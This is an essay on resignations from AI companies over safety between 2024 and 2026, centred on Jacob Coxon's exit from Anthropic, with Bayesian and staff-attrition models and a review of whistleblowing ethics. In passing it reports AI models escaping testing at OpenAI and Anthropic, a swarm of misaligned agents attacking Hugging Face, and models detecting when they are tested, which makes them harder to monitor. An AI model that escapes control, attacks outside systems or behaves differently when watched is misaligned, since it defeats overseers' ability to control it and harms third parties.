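Silent resignations are probably the most common kind, although nobody can count them. An employee who wants a good reference might tell the exit interviewer she needs a rest. The company loses her work and records a false reason for her departure, and outsiders learn nothing. If she makes a public statement, colleagues, journalists and regulators learn why she left, but she may lose the reference and some friends.

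Some people leave for a rival they think is more careful, or start one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. Such a move can improve the rival's safety work, but it also strengthens another competitor in the race and usually gives the person shares in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how job choices can put pressure on companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible, because a company that keeps losing good people for the same stated reason can tell what it needs to change.

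Others go to an evaluator, a non-profit or a government. Joe Benton left Anthropic for the evaluator METR. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo founded a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit research group, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. People who make these moves can no longer fix the company's products themselves, but they can often publish what a company would rather keep quiet. Evaluators still depend on companies to give them access, unless a law requires it.

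### Resignations from 2024 to 2026

The best-known people to leave on grounds of principle in these years, apart from Jacob Coxon, gave these reasons:

- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as AI approached human abilities. The company later withdrew the exit terms he had refused to sign.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.
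- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his research but told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.
- February 2026: Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence answers.
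- Late August 2026: Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team because he thought that competition made every leading company invest too little in safety, and that outsiders could not see what was happening inside.
- By early October 2026: David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

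Hitzig and Sharma left in the same week, but outsiders could check her reasons much more easily than his. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, she argued in the *New York Times* that users had given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor", and that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. Anyone can check in a year or two whether the ads are still labelled and whether ChatGPT's answers have started to favour advertisers.

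Sharma's letter, quoted by Gizmodo, described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", which he had seen in himself, in the organisation and in society. He planned to study poetry. The letter may be an honest description of how commercial pressure feels, but it named no decision that Anthropic should reverse, so a manager would not know what to change. Anthropic's correction about his job title was useful to readers who thought he ran all its safety work, but it did not address what he had written.

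Readers also get used to these letters. PC Gamer quoted a commentator who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" with enough material for an anthology. A resignation seven months later drew more attention than all the earlier ones.

### Jacob Coxon's charges

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, but almost all of that time was at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Unlike Leike, Sharma and Benton, he had not worked in safety; his job was to help make the models more capable.

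He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. Two months later, Zarkesh made much the same complaint about Anthropic in a letter, drawing on longer experience.

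In a post reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives choose milder words for the press "to sound sensible". According to CTech, he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged other employees to rethink their work, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and said he was leaving the industry.

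Coxon was more measured in his interview with Mills, a day after the posts. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company racing its rivals would eventually cut corners and weaken its oversight. He thought Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. That difficulty, together with the pressure to win, led him to resign.

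Coxon could consistently call the company irresponsible despite having seen it compromise nothing, because he objected to the race itself, and a company could take part in the race while following all its safety procedures. His objection had the widest of the four scopes that Widder and colleagues describe, in which an engineer questions the organisation's reason for existing. There was therefore no shortened test or falsified report for an investigator to examine. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe.

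Critics thought Coxon had been at Anthropic too briefly to judge it. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post sympathetic to him, cites a Daily Caller report that he joined only in July, which would make his stay two months instead of four. Even in four months, he can have seen little of how the company makes its largest decisions. But a newcomer has had less time to get used to how a company works, so his first impressions may be useful. He could also compare two companies from the inside, which few of his critics could do.

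### Why a costly exit is more believable

Anyone can claim to be alarmed. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can be more informative than a claim if it is so demanding that people who lack the quality it signals would not find it worthwhile. In his main example, employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the course taught her nothing, because less able people would find the course too hard to be worth the trouble.

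An employee who resigns before her shares vest loses the same amount of money whether she is sincere or an opportunist. But if she sincerely believes that her work may help to kill people, she suffers every day she stays, so she may think it worth giving up the shares to leave. An opportunist can wait comfortably until the shares vest and then resign in protest.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher resigns and says that her company's course is dangerous. Beforehand, an outsider thought it equally likely that she sincerely believed this and that she didn't. If she didn't, she may want attention, or a nobler reason for leaving than a quarrel with her boss. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

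odds that she is sincere = earlier odds × (share of sincere people who would resign this way ÷ share of others who would)

Suppose that an employee is as likely to be sincere as not, and that 20% of sincere employees and 10% of the others would leave if it cost them no money. The odds that someone who leaves is sincere are then 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If leaving costs a lot of money, perhaps only 8% of sincere employees and 1% of the others would do it, which raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

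| | Chance that she is sincere | Chance that the danger is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before she resigns | 50% | 50% |
| After a free exit | 67% | 53% |
| After a costly exit | 89% | 58% |

The last column needs another assumption, because sincere people can be wrong. Suppose the outsider also thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that 60% of researchers at such companies would sincerely believe in it if it were real and 40% if it weren't. A costly exit then raises the chance that the danger is real to only 58%, and even certainty that the researcher was sincere would raise it only to 60%. Giving up the shares is therefore good evidence that she believes in the danger, but weak evidence that the danger is real.

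The costs also make such resignations rare. In the example, 15% of all researchers would resign in protest if it cost them nothing, but only 4.5% would if it cost them a lot. A company with valuable unvested shares may therefore have few protest resignations even when half its researchers are alarmed.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim about extinction "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to the culture of the AI companies. Hamiel thinks researchers there would believe in the danger whether or not it was real, in which case their belief is not evidence of it. If he is right about the culture, ten resignations would hardly be better evidence than one, because the ten people would have got the belief from each other.

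But people outside the leading companies hold this belief too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These are still opinions, but the influence of colleagues within a company can't explain all of them.

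### What weakens the signal

Coxon says he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Nolan reports that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so Coxon probably gave up a good deal of money. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

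Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, which weakens the signal sent by his resignation. Money elsewhere makes a loss easier to bear, and the same resignation would have been harder for someone with debts and children. The shares are less convincing as a motive for his warning. A warning aimed only at Anthropic might have helped OpenAI, its main rival, but Coxon criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and a ban on improving models would hurt both companies. Kokotajlo took the larger risk in one respect, since he stood to lose shares he had already earned.

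Fame is also a reward. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Some sceptics took this as a sign of coordination. The campaign probably was planned, but that is weak evidence about his sincerity, because someone who wants to warn the public needs an audience just as much as someone who wants to be famous. He also could not have counted on the attention, as Sharma's letter had reached about a million views and then faded.

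A new job weakens the signal more when the new employer benefits from the warning. Leike moved to a competitor that advertised itself as the safer company. METR exists because people think AI systems may be dangerous, so Benton now has a professional reason to keep believing that. He may have chosen METR because he already believed it, and his arguments should be judged on their merits either way. Coxon had no new AI job to promote. If he later takes a paid campaigning job, that would be a mild reason to doubt what he says then, but not to doubt what he gave up in September.

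### A hundred million views

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024. paddo put the figure at 169 million by 13 September. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who saw the announcement is lower, but it clearly reached far more people than any earlier resignation.

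Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had made similar arguments at least four times since 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg thinks public opinion had changed since then. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, around when Sharma resigned, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. People who were already angry about their electricity bills were more willing to believe the worst about AI companies.

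Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no reason to think him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

paddo attributes the reach of Coxon's account to the replies it drew. When earlier critics left, their former employers said nothing, but this time Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the central claim. Benton, whom Lichtenberg and paddo both count as an Anthropic researcher although he had already left, called the account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was now needed, and two of the company's safety staff, speaking for themselves, said that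 the companies should slow down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once they see others do so.

The two kinds of cascade can easily happen together. Hubinger didn't get his opinion from a viral post, since Benton, whom he used to manage, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade. But millions of people who had never thought about the question may well have been swayed by repetition.

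Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

### What the companies did next

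Anthropic said in a statement to CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

The trouble had already begun in July, when models escaped from testing at both companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. This makes it doubtful that a researcher four months into the job changed his employer's policy within a week.

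| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign the letter on pacing |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the attack |
| Late August | Benton leaves Anthropic |
| By early September | OpenAI and Anthropic take steps to pause training while they investigate incidents |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
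| 11 September | Benton explains why he left |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises to admit outside evaluators |
| 30 November | Amodei announces further limits on Anthropic |

Coxon's resignation can't have caused the pauses in training, because the companies had already paused by then. It probably didn't produce the substance of Amodei's essay either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two things had convinced him over the last few months: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned AI agents could do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

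The chief executive's own account doesn't settle the matter, because he has reasons not to credit a critic who has just resigned. But the essay sets out a three-step plan, starting with a commitment to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and a large company is unlikely to agree on that in four days. Coxon more likely affected when the essay came out, how people read it, or how firmly it was worded. Drafts from before 8 September would show this, if Anthropic released them.

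A company may act soon after a critic's statement without being influenced by it. Benton called for independent assessments of AI companies on 11 September, and Amodei promised embedded evaluators the next day, naming METR as an example of who might do the work. The promise matches Benton's demands much better than it matches Coxon's, but Benton's blog post is very unlikely to have changed Anthropic's policy overnight. Both men were responding to the events of that summer.

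Coxon's resignation most clearly changed what other people said in public, and when. Benton had meant to write about his decision "at some point", and says that Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more immediately. Hubinger and Marks were also replying to Coxon. These statements in turn made it harder for executives to present such fears as fringe opinions. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, note that chief executives' calls for a slowdown also added to the public attention that Coxon's post had started.

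Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, it announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). These delays are a real but small disadvantage in a race. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

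Some critics wanted far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After seeing that the waiting period was 14 days, he thought 85 kilometres an hour would have been a better figure than 50. Anthropic called the waiting period an experiment and a small first step. Amodei still thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, so he has not accepted the remedy Coxon had in mind.

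Pacing may also be good for business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, which at least suggests that investors weren't alarmed. A company may slow down because of a dangerous incident, an angry public and the cost of computing power all at once, and nothing published so far separates their effects. The test would be whether Anthropic keeps to its delay if a rival takes the lead during it.

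### Who is left after the worried people go

When worried employees leave, they can no longer raise objections inside the company. Hirschman saw this as a general weakness of exit. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members who would have fought hardest to improve it. When a state school declines, for example, these are the parents who move their children to private schools.

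A simple model shows how quickly this could change a company. Suppose a research department has 100 people, 40 of whom are worried about safety. Each year 30% of the worried people and 10% of the others leave, and the company replaces everyone who goes. In the first year, 12 worried people and 6 others leave. If 40% of the 18 recruits are worried, about 7 worried people arrive, which brings the number of worried people in the department to about 35. The table also shows what happens if the company's reputation puts worried applicants off, so that only 20% of recruits are worried.

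| After | Worried staff, if 40% of recruits are worried | Worried staff, if 20% of recruits are worried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 40 | 40 |
| 1 year | 35 | 32 |
| 3 years | 29 | 21 |
| 5 years | 24 | 15 |
| Long run | 18 | 8 |

In the long run, the ratio of worried to unworried staff equals the ratio among recruits multiplied by the unworried group's leaving rate and divided by the worried group's leaving rate. If 40% of recruits are worried, the ratio is 40/60 × 10/30, or 2 worried people for every 9 others. The worried share of staff therefore falls from 40%, where it would stay if both groups left at the same rate, to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind and the company has dismissed no one. A director who surveyed the staff each year would see concern falling and might think the safety programme was working.

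OpenAI in 2024 is the obvious real case. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI and that about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one, without planning to leave together. Losing nearly half within months is faster than any loss in the table.

However, this count comes from one former employee, and it covers safety staff, who are not the same group as worried staff. Some of the 14 may have left for ordinary reasons, while some worried people worked on capabilities, as Coxon later did. The model also depends on the difference between two leaving rates, and Kokotajlo gave only one. If researchers in the rest of the company had left at the same rate, the departures would not have changed the balance of opinion, though losing that many specialists would still have set back safety work.

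Some of those who resigned stayed in the industry. Leike and some of his former colleagues continued their research at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. If worried researchers keep moving to the company they trust most, the most careful company will have plenty of internal critics, and the least careful, where critics would be most useful, will have hardly any. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but later decided that Anthropic wasn't safe enough either.

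### When a departure makes others speak

The model leaves out how leavers affect the opinions of those who stay. In its first year, the number of worried people falls by about five. If the departures made five unworried colleagues start worrying, that would cancel the loss. Five isn't many in a department of 100, particularly if someone well liked resigns and explains why.

A director who knows how many employees are worried still doesn't know how many will speak. Twenty worried employees who object in meetings are more useful to the company than forty who keep quiet. A public resignation can make speaking less risky for everyone else, because it starts a conversation nobody else wanted to start. In Granovetter's terms, the person who leaves acts first, and colleagues with low thresholds follow.

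In the week after Coxon left, two team leaders at Anthropic and two safety staff at OpenAI said publicly what many people had only said in private. Similarly, students in Asch's experiments whose ally left the room held out against the majority better than those whose ally joined it. Coxon left without changing his position, and his colleagues still had his arguments.

But most of the people who replied were safety researchers, Hubinger and Marks were senior, and Hubinger had already signed the July letter. Their replies show that a resignation can bring existing worries into the open, but not that it creates new ones. A junior engineer at either company might have concluded instead that people with her worries belong outside the company. Bengio's call in October for safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies would have encouraged that view.

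The effect on recruitment could be larger than on current staff. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. If that reputation suffers, fewer worried people will apply, and the company will move from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one. But an applicant who sees team leaders openly agree with a critic and keep their jobs may decide that she could speak openly there.

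An AI company could find out which of these effects is stronger, because it knows who raised safety concerns in reviews or signed the July letter and who has since left. If those employees are leaving much faster than colleagues in similar jobs, the company is losing the people who warn it about problems, whatever the staff survey shows. Someone independent would have to do the counting, because employees would soon stop raising concerns if they learned that their managers were keeping a list of those who did.

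## The ethics of speaking up, staying and leaving

A worried employee can't work out whether she ought to leave her company by counting how many others have left. Ruth, the researcher in the invented example, saw her company stop a two-week biological-weapons test of a model after four days. The company will release the model on Monday, and she has to decide whether to tell anyone outside and whether to keep working there.

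### De George's conditions

The best-known rule for the first decision comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who was writing about engineers in large corporations. In the passage quoted by Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he says that engineers may go public about an unsafe product if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concern.
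3. If their immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

For De George, they have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

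The first three conditions protect the company from hasty accusations, and the last two mean that an employee has no duty to ruin her career if doing so would achieve nothing. Whistleblowers often lose their jobs and sometimes go to prison, so one might hesitate to call whistleblowing a duty at all, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) points out.

Suppose that Ruth's company has broken no rule and that the four days of testing showed nothing alarming. De George's first condition is hard to apply here, because Ruth knows only that the model might do harm. Read literally, the condition would rule out almost every warning about a catastrophe, so it makes more sense to weigh the severity of the harm by its probability. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping somebody kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which is clearly serious.

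Ruth can tell her manager and write to the board, but the board may not reply before Monday. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a version of the conditions that lets an employee skip some internal steps if taking them all would be unreasonably dangerous for her or for other people. Under that version, Ruth may go public, provided she leaves out the test questions, which could help an attacker.

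Whether Ruth must go public depends partly on the wording of the fourth condition. TU Delft's version requires evidence that her view of the threat is correct, which Ruth lacks because the company cancelled the ten days of work that could have supplied it. De George's own wording is easier to meet, since an impartial observer might agree that releasing a model with this test unfinished is bad policy, whatever the test would have found. But the fifth condition still fails, because a regulator may have no power to stop a legal release. De George therefore permits Ruth to go public but doesn't require it.

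This result is troubling if it depends on her lack of evidence. Under the stricter wording, a company could free its staff from any duty to warn the public simply by not looking for dangers.

### Davis's alternative

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory of whistleblowing doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, one of the booster engineers who had objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the shuttle broke apart, when it was too late to prevent the deaths. If the duty to speak came only from the power to prevent harm, he would have had little reason to testify about that flight, yet many people think he did what he should have done.

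In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, Davis proposes that the duty should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, if all of these are true:

- She learned it through her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily.
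- The organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
- Her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks.
- She has good grounds for believing both that the organisation is doing wrong and that her work contributes.

On Davis's view, Ruth could have a duty to speak up even without proof that the model is dangerous or any prospect of success. She has to judge whether it is seriously wrong to release a model after four days of a two-week weapons test. It may well be, even if the model turns out to be harmless, just as drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. She also has to judge whether her work contributes to the wrong. If the company tells customers that a specialist team tested the model for biological risks, her four days of testing help make the release look safe. Davis would then require her to correct that impression, which she could do by telling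 a regulator in confidence.

Resigning quietly would not be enough, because the company could go on citing her test after she had gone.

The theory has an obvious gap. A colleague in sales who hears about the test at lunch has no duty to speak under Davis's theory, because he contributed nothing to the test. This holds even if Ruth is too frightened to speak and he is the only other person who knows. Defenders of the standard theory also reply that Davis misread both that theory and model cases such as Challenger. Davis's theory is most useful as a supplement to De George's. It explains why someone whose work reassures the public owes more than a bystander, though bystanders may owe something too.

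Another view, mentioned in an Oxford University Press publication, is that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. Knowing about the unfinished test could help a hospital decide whether to use the model, even if nobody stopped the release. But people could use almost any information a company keeps secret, so this view needs some limit to allow for legitimate secrets.

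These conditions hardly apply to Jacob Coxon, although one headline called him a whistleblower. According to CIO Wiki, an online reference site, definitions of whistleblowing usually include the disclosure of non-public information. Coxon gave his opinion of the race between AI companies and acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. Someone in his position doesn't need to try every internal channel before speaking publicly, but he owes the public an accurate account, which includes making clear how little he saw.

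### Carlsmith's case for staying

Ruth might tell a regulator and keep her job, so the decision to stay needs a separate argument. Joe Carlsmith made one in an essay before joining Anthropic in November 2025. The essay is unusual because he agrees with so much of the case against the company. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thinks nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he finds for trying to build such a system is that someone else may do so anyway.

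He took the job anyway, partly because he thought he was well suited to the work, which was to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He admits that most of the risk may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving it would achieve little. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also wanted to see one up close, and he expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay.

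His other main reason is that a leading company can publish evidence of dangerous behaviour in its own models, show the industry how to test for danger, and support regulation with the credibility of a firm that would have to obey it. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since many of them might be working for governments, non-profits or rivals that badly need them.

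He adds in a footnote that he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good in a way that cripples its own business. This greatly weakens the case for a careful company at the frontier, because the most valuable thing such a company could do might be to stop at a critical moment while its rivals carried on.

Axios compared the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, and one could argue that each should therefore stop, since that is what it wants all of them to do. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever others do, so they would not follow a company that withdrew. He may be right about them, but Zarkesh observed that a company that justifies itself as better than its rivals has a reason to think badly of them. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, thinks the company was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the attack on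 Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that something can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs.

For Carlsmith, whether Anthropic does more good than harm does not settle whether it is right to work there. He knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there, just as a good doctor might be right to work in a brutal prison.

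Carlsmith also takes seriously the risks that his colleagues and his shares in the company could distort his views, and that outsiders could read his presence as an endorsement. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that it would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could otherwise write freely as long as he spoke only for himself. One reader commented that the essay amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another answered that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and the replies differently. Both comments are fair, and his argument depends heavily on how much good he can do from inside the company.

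### Bengio's case for leaving

Eleven months later, Yoshua Bengio wrote to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He shares most of Carlsmith's fears but draws the opposite conclusion. He grants that insiders have far better information and resources, and says he isn't judging people who stay. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

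Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the recent AI incidents alongside Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and found their speeches very similar to his own. He complains that they say they have a choice but don't act as if they believe it. He compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate AI in time.

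He also rejects the arguments that America must get ahead of China and that each company must get ahead of the others because, he says, neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. That doesn't quite answer the arguments. If one company had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival a 20% chance, neither would be fit to continue, but it would matter a great deal which of them was ahead. The belief that one company is safer than its rivals does more damage because each company holds it about itself, which gives all of them a reason to keep racing.

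Bengio's letter is partly a recruitment appeal. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. His interest in recruiting is a reason to check his claims, but the existence of such groups also strengthens his case. A researcher who leaves for unrelated work only withdraws her contribution, whereas one who moves to a safety organisation can also use her skills against the danger.

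Carlsmith had already replied to part of this in his essay. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but thinks somebody must also learn how to make advanced systems safe, since many proposals for a pause are meant to allow time for that work. Insiders can also support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This reply works against someone who wants safety-minded people to only campaign for a pause, but less well against Bengio, who is asking them to do safety research somewhere else.

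### Replaceability as a formula

Much of the disagreement concerns what would happen if a particular person left. Carlsmith starts from the assumption that anyone who joins an institution will strengthen whatever it is already doing. If the institution is harmful overall, she should expect to do harm, unless her own work pushes hard enough in a better direction. A simple formula separates the parts of that judgement:

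effect of staying = (her work − her replacement's work) + influence on decisions − speed and legitimacy added to the race

The bracket covers the job itself and counts only the faults that Ruth would find and the next person would miss. Influence on decisions is the chance that she changes a decision, multiplied by the harm this prevents. The last term covers the help she gives to the race. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a leading AI company, argues that labs will use their own safety research to make models more capable wherever they can.

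Safety research inside an AI company can speed up the AI race as well as make it safer. The researcher's presence also earns the company trust, or legitimacy. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

An assessment of whether someone should work at an AI company should count only the effects, good and bad, that would not happen without her. One more safety researcher may hardly improve a company's safety, as critics of safety jobs sometimes argue, but she will probably not speed up its AI development much either. It would be inconsistent to ignore her good effects as negligible while counting the bad ones in full.

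Suppose Ruth applies the formula to the coming year and measures everything in points of expected harm prevented. She is slightly better at the job than her replacement would be, and stopping one unsafe release would be worth 100 points.

| | If the company often listens | If it seldom listens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her work minus her replacement's | +3 | +3 |
| Influence on decisions | 6% chance × 100 = +6 | 1% chance × 100 = +1 |
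| Speed and legitimacy added | −5 | −5 |
| Effect of staying | +4 | −1 |

The answer depends on Ruth's influence, because the other terms are the same in both columns. She should stay if her chance of stopping an unsafe release is above 2% a year, and leave if it is below.

She can barely tell from her own experience which side of that line she is on, because in a typical year she will stop nothing, whether her chance of stopping a release is 1% or 6%. She would learn more by asking colleagues how many releases they have stopped. If 30 colleagues with the same chance have each worked there for three years, together they should have stopped about five releases at 6%, but only about one at 1%. She should also be suspicious of a high estimate, because her unvested shares give her a reason to want one, and because companies have usually refused when employees asked them to give up large sums.

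The totals compare staying with leaving and then doing nothing useful. If Ruth could prevent 6 points of harm at an outside evaluator, she should go there even if her company often listens. Carlsmith thinks the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic is an opportunity to do better work elsewhere.

### George the chemist

Some philosophers think a calculation like this leaves out something important even when the numbers are right. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that if George turns the job down, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will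 pursue the research more zealously.

By the formula, George should probably take the job, since he would do less harm than his replacement. Williams thought this answer overlooks the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to other people's. If George has to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans change which choice does the least harm, he loses his integrity, in the sense that his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

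Coxon's situation was closer to George's than Carlsmith's is, because Coxon's work on pretraining contributed directly to what he had come to fear. Hearing that his successor might worry less would not have helped him much. A safety researcher usually works against the danger, so she can stay without spending her days on something she opposes. Her position becomes more like George's if the company mainly uses her tests to make unsafe products easier to sell.

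George could also do good only by working less hard than the other man would, presumably without telling his employer. An AI researcher who stays to slow a project down would have to deceive her colleagues every day, and none of them would learn that she objected.

Integrity doesn't settle every case. Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who must either shoot one prisoner or let soldiers kill all 20. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but that the choice was harder than a count of lives would suggest. If a researcher had good reason to think her staying would prevent a catastrophe, discomfort with her employer would be a weak reason to leave. Integrity is a stronger reason to leave when the benefit of staying is small or speculative, as it is in most jobs.

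### When one person makes no difference

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds each airman who firebombed Dresden in February 1945 accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally played his part in it. He holds this even though so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned if any one of them had been absent. A researcher who builds AI models may likewise say that she adds nothing to the danger because her company would replace her within a month, but on Kutz's view this would not clear her.

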